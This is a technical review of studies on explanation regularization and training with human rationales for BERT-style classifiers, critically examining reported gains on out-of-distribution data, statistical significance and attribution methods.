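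| Task | No cue (%) | Planted cue (%) | Correlation with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (two labels) | 91.6 / 89.2 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 0.49 / 0.18 |
| CREAK (fact checking) | 84.2 / 85.0 | 69.1 / 79.1 | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| SBIC (offensive posts) | 79.0 / 75.0 | 68.4 / 70.8 | 0.37 / 0.29 |
| ComVE (plausible sentences) | 97.0 / 95.6 | 91.9 / 91.7 | 0.14 / 0.10 |

Explanations helped most on e-SNLI and CREAK, where ordinary training had made the model rely heavily on the cue. On ComVE, the model hardly used the cue after ordinary training, and explanations did not improve accuracy. The size of the e-SNLI gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper lists two accuracies, 76.0% and 85.8%, for ordinary training with the tense cue.

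As a control, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. On e-SNLI and CREAK, with three of the cues, these irrelevant explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the correct ones, so most of the benefit came from the explanations' content.

With irrelevant explanations, the correlation with the cue, ignoring sign, averaged 0.40 on CREAK and 0.34 on e-SNLI, well above the 0.25 and 0.19 with correct explanations. The signed average was lower with irrelevant explanations than with correct ones, but this doesn't indicate less reliance, because negative correlations for the cluster cue (−0.43 on CREAK and −0.30 on e-SNLI) cancelled positive values for the other cues.

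GPT-3 wrote explanations that were nearly as useful as human ones when it was given the correct labels and ten human examples. Its explanations raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 10.1 points, compared with 13.1 points for human explanations.

Two other results show that the method is not always useful. On e-SNLI with the cluster cue, explanations improved accuracy only when the cue's correlation with the label was above about 0.8. The smallest GPT-3 model gained 1.8 points on average with planted cues but lost 13.2 points without them.

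### Natural shortcuts and more training data

Ross, Peters and Marasović tested whether training on written explanations makes models rely less on the shortcuts already in SNLI. They fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, using five seeds for each setting. Their models wrote the label before the explanation.

Explanations tended to raise accuracy with little training data and lower it with more. With 1,000 examples, they improved BART-large, one of the stronger models, by 1.1 points on the SNLI test set, 1.6 on SNLI-hard, and 1.8 on pairs that people had edited to change the label. Shuffled explanations reduced accuracy on all three. On a small set of 333 test pairs where common cues point to the wrong label, explanations lowered the accuracy of the smaller BART-base by 4.5 points with 10,000 examples and 2.8 with 100,000.

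Ludan and colleagues also found their gains with 1,000 examples, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. But Ludan and colleagues used a much larger model, stronger cues and the opposite output order, and neither study varied these one at a time, so it is unclear whether explanations would still help a large model trained on plenty of data.

### Nineteen unseen datasets

Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested explanation-writing models on a much wider range of data: nine NLI datasets, six for fact checking and four for detecting errors in automatic summaries. They fine-tuned two open models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, on either e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. They used either the full dataset or between 1 and 128 examples per class, and compared several ways of choosing those examples.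 They trained about 700 models, all of which wrote the label before the explanation.

The source of the training data had a large effect. With 128 examples per class, OLMo had an average OOD F1 score of 63.2 when trained on e-FEVER and 55.7 when trained on e-SNLI. Training on e-FEVER also raised the NLI average from 55.0 to 61.0, so the advantage extended beyond fact checking. The e-FEVER model scored 84.6 on the e-SNLI test set, close to the 86.0 of the model trained on e-SNLI, whereas the e-SNLI model scored only 61.9 on e-FEVER.

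The other choices mattered less. No method of selecting examples consistently beat random selection, and small samples often did about as well as the full dataset. T5 improved little with more examples, probably because its earlier training had included NLI data.

These experiments do not show whether the explanations helped, because Yang and colleagues did not train matching models on labels alone. For example, the better results with e-FEVER could come from its longer and more varied passages.

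They also report that models with more accurate labels wrote better explanations. Part of this link comes from the scoring, in which a separate model rated how well each explanation justified the correct label. A model that defended a wrong label well would still get a low rating. A high rating also does not show which words a model used to choose its label.

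## ER-Test: sentiment and inference models on unseen data

Joshi and colleagues also trained models on labels alone, which Yang and colleagues did not. Their framework, ER-TEST, compares this training with 18 versions of ER and tests every model on data from sources not used in its training.

ER-Test used BigBird-Base, a transformer that can read 4,096 tokens at once, with λ set to 1, and averaged each result over three random seeds. It trained the sentiment models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which people had marked the important words, and the inference models on e-SNLI and its highlights.

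### Three kinds of test

*Unseen datasets* are existing test sets for the same task. The sentiment models classified Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and much longer film reviews from Movies. The inference models classified MNLI pairs. The score for inference is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

*Contrast sets* use small edits that usually change the correct label, such as replacing "great" with "awful" in a positive sentence. Contrast consistency is the percentage of original examples for which a model correctly labels both the original and all its edited versions. A model that gave every sentiment review and its edited version the same label would be right half the time but have zero consistency. The contrast sets came from IMDb film reviews for sentiment and a set called LIT for inference.

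*Functional tests* use sentences built from templates, and each test checks one ability. For example, in "Nolan is a great director", a vocabulary test replaces "great" with "very good", a robustness test misspells the name, an entity test swaps in another name, and a logic test inserts "not", which is the only one of these changes that makes the sentence negative.

The failure rate is the percentage of these sentences that a model gets wrong. Because some tests are much harder than others, Joshi and colleagues rescaled each one:

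normalized failure rate = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

Here f is a model's failure rate, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest rates among the models. If three models fail 60%, 45% and 40% of the logic tests, their normalized rates are 1, 0.25 and 0. But rescaling can make a tiny difference look large. In one sentiment comparison, average failure rates ran from 1.5% to 1.9% on the entity tests and from 26% to 35% on the logic tests, yet rescaling gives both ranges equal weight.

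### Three attributions and six losses

The 18 versions combine six losses with three sources of attribution: input times gradient, final-layer attention, and UNIREX, which trains a model to predict which tokens matter.

Each loss compares a token's attribution s, between 0 and 1, with the human mark r, which is 1 for an important token and 0 otherwise. The table shows the penalty for one important token. The order loss values are for a case where the highest-scoring unimportant token has a score of 0.8.

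| Loss | Penalty per token | s = 0.7 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (s − r)² | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Absolute error | Size of s − r | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Huber | Half the squared error | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy | −r log s | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| KL divergence | r log(r/s) | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| Order | (s/0.8 − 1)² if s is below 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

Huber loss normally switches to a gentler penalty for large errors, but here it switches only above an average error of 1, which scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed. With 0/1 marks, the printed formulas for cross-entropy and KL divergence are also identical. Yet their results differ by as much as 16 points on Movies with UNIREX, so either the runs were very noisy or the code did not follow the formulas. An example command in Joshi and colleagues' public code uses cross-entropy for important tokens and absolute error for the rest,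 a combination the paper's formulas don't include.

Absolute error did best overall on sentiment. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the marked words in a sentence are not all equally important, so a good loss should allow intermediate scores. They think the stricter losses penalize any departure from the marks too heavily, while order loss is too lax because it only requires an important token to score slightly higher than the unimportant ones.

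This explanation is plausible for cross-entropy, whose penalty grows without limit as s approaches zero. It does not work for squared error, which penalizes intermediate scores less than absolute error does. If people mark a word as important in 70% of similar sentences, squared error is lowest when the word's score is 0.7, while absolute error is lowest when it is 1.

### Sentiment results

The table shows accuracy on the four review datasets and contrast consistency on IMDb, in percent.

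| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | IMDb consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ER | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 73.90 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 81.48 |
| Input times gradient, order | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 69.74 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 81.28 |
| Attention, cross-entropy | 94.89 | 91.55 | 93.92 | 94.83 | 81.76 |
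| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.65 | 90.15 | 92.07 | 94.50 | 76.30 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 29.30 |

On SST itself, no version of explanation regularization was significantly better than ordinary training. On unseen reviews, the version using attention with absolute error raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Amazon, 2.7 on Yelp and 6.3 on Movies. All six attention versions beat ordinary training on all three datasets.

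Several UNIREX versions did much worse than ordinary training. Joshi and colleagues had left out the part of UNIREX that makes its attributions faithful to the classifier, because it takes too much computation. Without it, the attribution model can learn to reproduce the human marks whether or not the classifier uses the marked words. With cross-entropy, IMDb consistency had a standard deviation of 33 points across runs, so some runs probably failed completely.

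On IMDb, the unguided model labelled 88.4% of the original reviews and 85.1% of the edited ones correctly, with a consistency of 73.9%. If each review had one edited version, the model got exactly one version wrong for about 26% of reviews and both wrong for less than 1%, so nearly all its failures came from giving both versions the same label. Guidance with attention and cross-entropy mainly reduced this kind of error, lowering the share of failed pairs from 26% to 18%.

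The losses ranked differently on the functional tests. With input times gradient, order loss had the lowest average failure rate, although it had done worst on unseen reviews. Absolute error helped most on sentences where a negation turns a negative statement positive, lowering the failure rate from 60% to 37%. Some of these averages are very unstable. On sentences with softening words, for example, squared error had a failure rate of 35% with a standard deviation of 46 points.

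### Three baseline runs

The gain on Movies depends heavily on the accuracy of the unguided model, which had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over three runs. One poor run could account for much of the gain. For example, accuracies of 82%, 93.5% and 94% would give the reported mean and standard deviation. The results with attention and absolute error varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the main uncertainty is how well the unguided model usually does.

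Joshi and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. Their test was one-sided, checking only for improvements over ordinary training. Applying it to the reported figures for attention with absolute error gives p-values of about 0.12 on Movies and 0.11 on Yelp. In an earlier workshop version, they marked the gains from input times gradient with absolute error as significant on both datasets, but the same calculation gives about 0.14 and 0.12. The best IMDb consistency is significant on its own, with a p-value of about 0.04.

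The number of comparisons weakens the evidence further. Testing 18 versions on four unseen datasets gives 72 comparisons, of which three or four would be significant by chance even if ER had no effect. The comparisons are also not independent. On each dataset, all 18 versions are compared with the same three runs of the unguided model, so one poor run would make them all look better. A simple correction for 18 tests requires a p-value below 0.003, and none of these sentiment results meets that threshold. More runs of the unguided model would help most. A later study repeated the sentiment experiment with fifteen seeds.

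ER-Test also has no random-mask control in its main tables or appendix. In the rows labelled "Random", the sentences to annotate were chosen at random, but they still have human marks. So even if the gain is real, it could come from adding any attribution penalty. It could also come from the stopping rule. Joshi and colleagues stopped training when the total loss on validation data no longer improved. For guided models this total included the attribution penalty, so guided and unguided models may have trained for different lengths of time.

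### Did the attributions move towards the marks?

In the version published in December 2022, Joshi and colleagues checked whether the attribution loss fell during training on SST, using input times gradient. They multiplied the raw attributions by 100 before converting them to scores between 0 and 1. Without this scaling, most scores stayed near 0.5 and the loss curves were nearly flat.

Even with the scaling, absolute error fell by only 1.3% from its highest to its lowest point, while squared error fell by 18% and order loss by 48%. Percentages for different losses are not strictly comparable, but order loss, which fell the most, gave the worst accuracy on unseen reviews, and absolute error, which hardly changed the attributions, gave the best.

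According to the workshop version, if the attribution loss does not fall, as here, a small improvement in accuracy is probably due to lucky seeds. Joshi and colleagues also plotted SST accuracy against attribution loss at different points in training and found that lower loss went with higher accuracy, which they took as support for ER. However, attribution loss explained at most 11% of the variation in accuracy, and both could have improved simply because training continued.

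Changing the penalty strength λ also had irregular effects. With input times gradient and absolute error, Movies accuracy was 95.5% at λ = 1, 90.7% at λ = 10 and 95.5% at λ = 100. The dip is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason for an intermediate penalty to do worse than both a weaker and a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues at least chose λ by the attribution loss on SST, as a practitioner could, rather than by results on the unseen reviews.

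### Inference results and a weak baseline

The table shows macro F1 on e-SNLI and MNLI, followed by accuracy on the edited LIT examples and LIT contrast consistency, both in percent.

| Training | e-SNLI F1 | MNLI F1 | LIT edited accuracy | LIT consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ER | 76.18 | 46.15 | 43.73 | 16.84 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 78.77 | 52.41 | 52.02 | 17.48 |
| Input times gradient, order | 79.11 | 55.26 | 52.78 | 16.20 |
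| Attention, squared error | 76.04 | 48.60 | 56.42 | 18.87 |
| Attention, Huber | 76.54 | 50.32 | 55.46 | 19.29 |
| UNIREX, cross-entropy | 69.05 | 40.94 | 47.12 | 11.99 |

Order loss raised the MNLI score by 9.1 points (p ≈ 0.03, before any correction for multiple tests). It also raised the score on e-SNLI, the training dataset, by 2.9 points. The workshop version marks the e-SNLI gain as significant, but the 2023 revision states that no ER model significantly improved performance on the training dataset.

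The unguided model was surprisingly weak. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary BERT model scored 89.8% on SNLI and 72.4% on MNLI, far above the best guided model in ER-Test. Using F1 instead of accuracy cannot explain the difference on SNLI, because its three labels are about equally common. BigBird is not the problem either, since it reached 94% on SST.

The most likely explanation is a small training set. The public code can train on a random subset of a large dataset, and the sample command selects only 1,000 examples. None of the three versions of the paper gives the number of e-SNLI examples used, so this is a guess. If it is right, the large MNLI gain applies to models with little training data. Stacey and colleagues gained less than one point on MNLI from a much stronger baseline.

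Contrast consistency rose at best from 16.8% to 19.3%, well within the variation between runs, and it fell slightly with order loss. Accuracy on the edited examples rose by 8 to 13 points in four of the guided models in the table, so they labelled more sentence pairs correctly but got few more complete sets right. In the functional tests, when a negation in the premise should have changed the answer, the unguided model failed 99.9% of the time, and the best model with input times gradient still failed 92% of the time.

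One column of the LIT results is unreliable. It should contain accuracy on the original examples, but it repeats the MNLI F1 scores exactly, including the standard deviations, for the unguided model and five of the six losses with input times gradient. Two different metrics would not agree this closely even on the same data. The error appears in the workshop version, the published version and the 2023 revision. It especially affects the published analysis, which compares models by how much their scores drop from the original to the edited examples. For these rows, the drop is the difference between an F1 score and an accuracy.

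### Word lists in place of marked sentences

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the marks on individual sentences with one list of words and phrases for the whole task. They merged two sentiment lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet, into about 170,000 entries, and removed 136 that were positive in one lexicon and negative in the other. About 93% of the SST training sentences contained at least one entry from the list.

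The list of sentiment words worked about as well as marks on each sentence. With input times gradient and absolute error, accuracy was 95.8% on Movies and 94.1% on Yelp using the list, and 95.5% and 94.6% using the marks. Joshi and colleagues suggest that general sentiment words carry over to new kinds of review better than details specific to SST. A comparison with a list of random words of the same overall frequency would have shown whether the sentiment words mattered.

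The published version and the 2023 revision use the same models but reach opposite conclusions about how the list affects performance on the contrast sets. The published version concludes that the list is worse because accuracy fell by 1.6 points from the original to the edited IMDb reviews, compared with 1.3 for the individual marks. But both models scored 89.8% on the edited reviews, and the drop was larger only because the model trained with the list did better on the originals. That model's contrast consistency was also higher, at 83.5% compared with 81.5%, so the revision concludes that the list is better. A drop in accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness, since a model that guesses at random has no drop.

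The functional tests slightly favoured the individual marks, with an average failure rate of 11.9% compared with 12.2% for the list.

### Fewer marks, and the time they take

Joshi and colleagues then marked only 5%, 15% or 50% of the SST sentences, again using input times gradient and absolute error. The best method was to choose sentences in which the unguided model's highest attributions were lowest, which usually means that no word stood out. With 5% of sentences (about 350) chosen this way, accuracy on Movies was 96.5%, slightly higher than with every sentence marked.

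Marking more sentences did not reliably improve accuracy. With the same selection rule, Movies accuracy fell to 95.3% when 15% of the sentences were marked and 93.5% when 50% were. With sentences chosen at random, it was 92.4%, 86.2% and 89.8% for the three budgets. Accuracy was worst when the marked sentences were those on which the unguided model was least confident, averaging 76.7% on Movies with half of the sentences marked.

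A single failed run seems to explain that last result, lowering the three-seed averages by 10 to 15 points. For the same setting, the workshop version gives 87.5% on Movies and 93.1% on Yelp, compared with 76.7% and 77.7% in the later versions. The reported means and standard deviations are almost exactly what would result if the workshop version averaged two runs and the later versions added a third that scored about 55% on Movies and 47% on Yelp. That run would still have scored 81% on SST.

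Joshi and colleagues timed 178 crowd workers on 200 SST sentences. Labelling a sentence took 141 seconds on average, marking the important words in an already labelled sentence took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, they then estimated the effect of different amounts of extra annotation time and concluded that 30 minutes of marking improves accuracy on unseen reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

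This conclusion is doubtful because 30 minutes is only enough time to mark 16 sentences. The comparison is also noisy. On IMDb, ten minutes of labelling adds four sentences to the original 1,000, yet consistency fell from 71.8% to 68.2%. Four correctly labelled sentences are very unlikely to cause a drop that large. With 48 hours of work, consistency rose to 73.4% with marking alone, 77.1% with labelling alone and 78.7% with both.

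The functional tests for this comparison contain another apparent copying error. According to the 2023 revision, 30 minutes of labelling gave by far the lowest failure rate of any labelling budget, but the detailed results for that budget are identical to those of the model trained with ER on the full SST dataset.

### Telling a hate-speech model what to ignore

In the appendix, the guidance specifies which words a model should ignore. Joshi and colleagues describe earlier work by Brendan Kennedy and colleagues (2020) on hate-speech classifiers that flagged almost any text containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay". Kennedy and colleagues listed these group names and penalized attribution on them.

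Joshi and colleagues applied this idea to posts from a white-supremacist forum, then tested the models on tweets (HatEval) and on posts from the social network Gab. They measured bias by the false positive rate difference:

FPRD = Σ_z |FPR_z − FPR_overall|

Here FPR is the share of harmless posts that a model flags as hateful, and z runs over the group names. If a model flags 10% of all harmless posts, 25% of those that mention one group, and 12% of those that mention another, its FPRD is 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The table shows results with input times gradient.

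| Training | Forum: accuracy (%) | Forum: FPRD | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Tweets: FPRD | Gab: accuracy (%) | Gab: FPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ER | 89.50 | 1.11 | 63.68 | 1.64 | 89.43 | 1.09 |
| Squared error | 89.46 | 2.18 | 64.30 | 1.99 | 88.19 | 1.50 |
| Absolute error | 89.59 | 1.39 | 63.30 | 1.80 | 88.07 | 1.43 |
| Huber | 89.50 | 1.90 | 64.85 | 2.11 | 87.77 | 1.84 |
| Cross-entropy | 89.42 | 1.87 | 63.54 | 1.87 | 88.99 | 1.36 |
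| Order | 89.21 | 0.56 | 64.46 | 0.92 | 92.84 | 0.59 |

Only order loss reduced the measured bias. The other four losses increased it on all three datasets, even though the guidance was meant to reduce it. This may be because the guidance labels group names as unimportant and every other word as important. In a 20-word post with one group name, 19 of the 20 terms in the squared or absolute error therefore reward attribution on other words, including "the" and "of". Order loss requires only that the group name score lower than the rest.

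The reduction with order loss is significant only on Gab, where the reported figures give a p-value of about 0.03. Accuracy on Gab also rose by 3.4 points. But a model that never flags anything has an FPRD of zero, so a low value could also mean that the model flags fewer posts overall. Ruling this out would require the share of hateful posts that each model caught, which the paper does not report.

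## Repeating the sentiment result with fifteen seeds and other attributions

Ferreira and colleagues repeated Joshi and colleagues' sentiment experiment with the same BigBird model but fifteen random seeds instead of three. They then used several attribution methods to test whether the guided models relied more on the marked words, and whether this reliance explained the gains on unseen reviews.

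The training set was SST's 6,920 short sentences. A heuristic marked words in these sentences using people's sentiment ratings of each phrase, so people had not marked the words directly. The unseen test data were 399 long film reviews from Movies and 5,000 reviews each from Yelp, IMDb and Amazon's film and television section. Ferreira and colleagues used absolute error as the explanation loss and set λ to 1.

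### Local and global attributions

Top-layer attention is a local attribution, limited to one layer. The study's other methods are global and follow information through all or most of the layers:

- *Attention rollout* combines the attention weights of all layers. It assumes that half of each position's new value comes from the position itself and half from the positions it attends to. Multiplying these weights from layer to layer traces the final representation back to the input tokens.
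- *Input times gradient* is global because the gradient passes through the whole network.
- *ALTI* combines layers in the same way as rollout, but it measures how much each token contributes to the output of a layer's attention block, and not only how much attention the token gets.
- *DecompX* splits every representation into contributions from the input tokens and carries these parts through each layer, including the feed-forward networks that rollout and ALTI leave out. One version stops at the last layer, and another also includes the classifier on top.

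Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer network, the position of "great" puts 80% of its attention on "film" and 20% on itself, while the classification token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the classification token puts all its attention on "great". Top-layer attention then gives "great" a score of 1 and "film" a score of 0, even though much of the information at "great" after the first layer came from "film". Rollout gives "great" 0.3, "film" 0.2 and the classification token 0.5.

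Only attention, rollout and input times gradient were fast enough to use in training, so Ferreira and colleagues used ALTI and DecompX purely as held-out checks. These two also described the unguided model most accurately when the researchers kept or removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured the effect on its predictions.

### A smaller gain, mostly from fewer poor runs

The table shows macro F1 for joint training, the ordinary form of ER.

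| Guided attribution | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Top-layer attention | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Rollout | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 | 91.88 | 84.15 |
| Input times gradient | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 | 91.30 | 84.29 |

With fifteen seeds, guiding attention raised macro F1 by 2.1 points on Movies and 0.7 on Yelp. The same kind of guidance had raised accuracy by 6.3 and 2.7 points with three seeds. The metrics differ, but half of the Movies reviews are positive, so accuracy and macro F1 should be close on that dataset.

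The two results are compatible. Across the fifteen runs, the standard deviation on Movies was 4.4 points without guidance and 2.4 with it. With that much variation, comparing three guided runs with three unguided ones could easily show anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. The larger gain reported in 2022 is within this range, but the fifteen-seed figure is the better estimate.

Fifteen runs still leave some doubt. The one-sided Welch test from ER-Test, applied to the reported figures, gives p-values of about 0.06 on Movies and 0.01 on Yelp, without correcting for testing three kinds of guidance on four datasets. If the true gain on Movies is 2 points, a study would need about 36 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting it.

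Ferreira and colleagues found that the average gain came largely from a few unguided runs that did badly on unseen reviews, and that guided training produced fewer such runs. This would be useful to someone who trains a single model, but the guidance may not be the cause. The unguided models used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the attention-guided ones used 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a lower learning rate can make training more stable. The stopping point also depended on the explanation loss in the guided runs, as it did in ER-Test. The study had no control with random marks.

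### Meeting the loss in the top layer only

Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility as the probability that a marked token gets a higher score than an unmarked one. Chance is 50%. The table shows the results on SST validation sentences.

| Guided attribution | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
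| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention raised its plausibility from 35.6 to 78.6. ALTI's plausibility rose from 59.0 to 64.5, and the other held-out attributions hardly changed. On decoy images, guidance also improved the guided attribution far more than the others.

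The increase in ALTI is too large to be noise, but ALTI includes the top layer's attention, so it would rise somewhat even if nothing else in the network had changed. One of the study's extra experiments supports this explanation. A model trained only to match the marks, not to predict sentiment, scored 89.0 on top-layer attention and 78.2 on ALTI, but only 53.0 on DecompX, below the unguided model's score.

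Ferreira and colleagues also calculated plausibility separately for each layer. Guiding attention changed the top layer but had little effect on the layers below it. Top-layer positions already mix information from many words, so the network can lower the explanation loss by attending to a marked word's position while still deciding the label from the same words as before. The researchers call this "hacking" the loss.

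Two unguided runs can also produce different attributions, so Ferreira and colleagues measured this normal variation. For each method, they compared the token rankings of guided and unguided runs, and then those of pairs of unguided runs. With attention guidance, only the rankings from top-layer attention clearly differed by more than the normal variation between unguided runs.

Rollout guidance barely raised the plausibility even of rollout's own attributions, from 27.9 to 28.7, yet the Movies score rose by 1.7 points. That gain may be chance (p ≈ 0.1), but if it is real, it is hard to explain by greater use of the marked words.

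The effect was weak partly because the penalty was small. The rollout loss was 0.064 after joint training and 0.032 in a model trained on that loss alone, so at λ = 1, meeting the guidance fully would have lowered the total loss by only about 0.03. Ferreira and colleagues tried values of λ up to 100, which brought the explanation loss to its minimum but raised the classification loss, more with rollout than with attention.

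### Forcing the explanation loss down

To study models that do match the marks, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the sum of two losses with a constrained problem:

minimize L_task, subject to L_expl ≤ b

Here L_expl is the explanation loss, and the bound b is close to the lowest value that training on this loss alone can reach. In practice, training works on

L_task + μ(L_expl − b)

and adjusts μ as it goes. The weight μ rises while the explanation loss is above the bound and falls once it is below. This differs from ordinary ER, where λ is fixed and the final explanation loss can be anything. The researchers kept only versions of each model whose explanation loss on validation data was less than 10% above the bound, a standard that none of the jointly trained models met.

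The last two columns of the table show plausibility on SST, first for the guided attribution and then for DecompX without the classifier.

| Constrained attribution | SST F1 | Movies F1 | Yelp F1 | IMDb F1 | Amazon F1 | Guided | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 | – | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 | 87.6 | 56.8 |
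| Rollout | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 | 89.1 | 81.3 |
| Input times gradient | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

With top-layer attention, the constraint raised the guided score further, from 78.6 to 87.6, and the gain on Movies disappeared. The DecompX score still did not change. If closer agreement with the marks had caused the original gain, the gain should have grown.

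The rollout constraint changed attributions throughout the network. DecompX plausibility rose from 57.5 to 81.3, so these models probably relied more on the marked words. But their scores fell on every dataset, including from 94.41 to 92.40 on Yelp.

Input times gradient was much harder to constrain. Both losses fell for only about one seed in three, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models until they had fifteen successful runs. Even among these, the Movies score averaged 75.80 with a standard deviation of 15 points.

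### Does relying on the marked words make a model less robust?

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words does not seem to cause the OOD gains. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the gains appeared when held-out attributions had barely changed and were absent when those attributions changed greatly.

The rollout results don't support the stronger claim that relying on these words harms robustness. The constraint lowered the SST score by 3.3 points but the scores on unseen reviews by only 1.5 to 2.5 points, so a simpler explanation is that it produced a worse classifier in general. The input times gradient results fit the stronger claim better, with a loss of 15 points on Movies and less than 3 on SST, but training was so unstable that they provide little evidence about which words a model should use.

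The constraint also requires more than reliance on the marked words, because the target for attention and rollout gives every marked token an equal share. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) reports that, on average, 46% of the tokens in an SST sentence are marked. If the heuristic marks a whole phrase such as "a work of great beauty", the target for "of" is the same as for "great". A model could concentrate on the most informative marked words and still have a high explanation loss.

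The bounds were also close to the lowest loss the models could reach. Ferreira and colleagues did not report results for looser bounds, so a moderate increase in reliance might still help. They say that researchers need to find out how much extra plausibility is desirable.

The constraint also worked less well on new kinds of review. To mark the words in 50 Yelp reviews, Ferreira and colleagues annotated a few examples by hand, had a language model mark the rest, and corrected its mistakes. On these reviews, the rollout constraint raised DecompX plausibility from 60.3 to 67.9, a gain of about 8 points compared with 24 on SST. The models had learned to use the marked words much more thoroughly in SST sentences than elsewhere.

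These results cover one pretrained model and one task. In SST, an ordinary sentiment model could learn most of the marked words from the labels. Human marks might add more on a task whose training data contain a strong shortcut.

### Choosing a run without shifted data

Ferreira and colleagues found no measure that could predict whether a run would do badly on unseen reviews. Among runs of the same kind, neither F1 nor plausibility on SST validation sentences predicted F1 on the unseen datasets. Plausibility on the Movies and Yelp reviews did not predict F1 on those same reviews either.

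The SST scores were so similar across seeds that they had little chance of predicting anything. For the unguided model, their standard deviation was 0.57 points, or about five of the 872 validation sentences. Scores differed more between training methods, and there a low SST score was informative, since both global constraints lowered the SST score and every OOD score. SST scores can therefore reveal a badly damaged model, but they cannot distinguish a good run from a poor one when both score about 93.

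### Random marks and other models

Checking only the trained rationales can be misleading on other tasks too. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained an inference model together with a module that selects the important words. Training with human-marked words raised the F1 between selected and marked words on e-SNLI from 0.25 to 0.79, but accuracy fell slightly on both unseen datasets, from 74.7% to 74.1% on MNLI and from 67.1% to 66.1% on HANS.

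Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added the control missing from both sentiment studies. They guided the top-layer attention of BERT and DeBERTa with either human marks or an equal number of random tokens, chosen from outside the human marks where possible. Random tokens often improved performance about as much as human marks did. With BERT trained on all of SST and squared error as the loss, F1 on Yelp was 0.78 without guidance and 0.80 with either kind of guidance.

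They suggest that guidance adds noise that prevents overfitting. To test this, they trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorizing examples. Only the unguided models began to overfit, and human and random marks gave similar loss curves. The same effect could explain why Ferreira and colleagues saw fewer poor runs.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked the models with SHAP, which estimates each token's average effect on the prediction across many combinations of the other tokens. Absolute-error guidance on SST raised the plausibility of BERT's attention from 49 to 83, but the plausibility of its SHAP attributions fell from 64 to 61.

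Human marks did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 75% of them, so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. On unaltered reviews, BERT's F1 was 0.55 without guidance, 0.57 with random marks and 0.83 with human marks, again using squared error. But when the punctuation pointed to the wrong label, all three models scored almost zero. The human marks helped BERT learn from the words, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted.

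SHAP plausibility in this experiment was 54 without guidance and 55 with human marks, despite the large difference in F1. A held-out attribution can therefore barely change while a model's behaviour changes. This weakens the case against ordinary attention guidance a little, although DecompX attributions did change when the rollout constraint changed the whole network. The results are also somewhat uncertain because they average only three seeds and the tables appear to contain copying errors. For example, BERT's in-distribution results for hate speech are identical to those for SST.

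Kamp and colleagues guided last-layer attention in four models with 110 to 160 million parameters, on 14 versions of six classification datasets. Average F1 improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset version. The clearest improvement was in how well BERT recognized arguments on new topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The two models that read only from left to right, Pythia and GPT-Neo, did not benefit on this task. Guidance also did not reliably make runs with different seeds agree more often on individual examples, so the greater stability that Ferreira and colleagues observed may not generalize.

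These are all small models by current standards. A limited search of arXiv found no repetition of the experiment on larger language models.

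## How to test whether a model still uses a penalized feature

The studies so far judged models by accuracy on shifted data, attributions, answers to edited inputs, and comparisons with control runs. These checks often disagreed because they measure different things. Of the eight tests compared in the table, only the swap test directly measures reliance on the penalized feature.

| Test | What to compute | What a pass shows | What it misses |
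|---|---|---|---|
| Feature swap | Share of predictions that change when only the feature changes | Little reliance, for the values tried | Other values of the feature |
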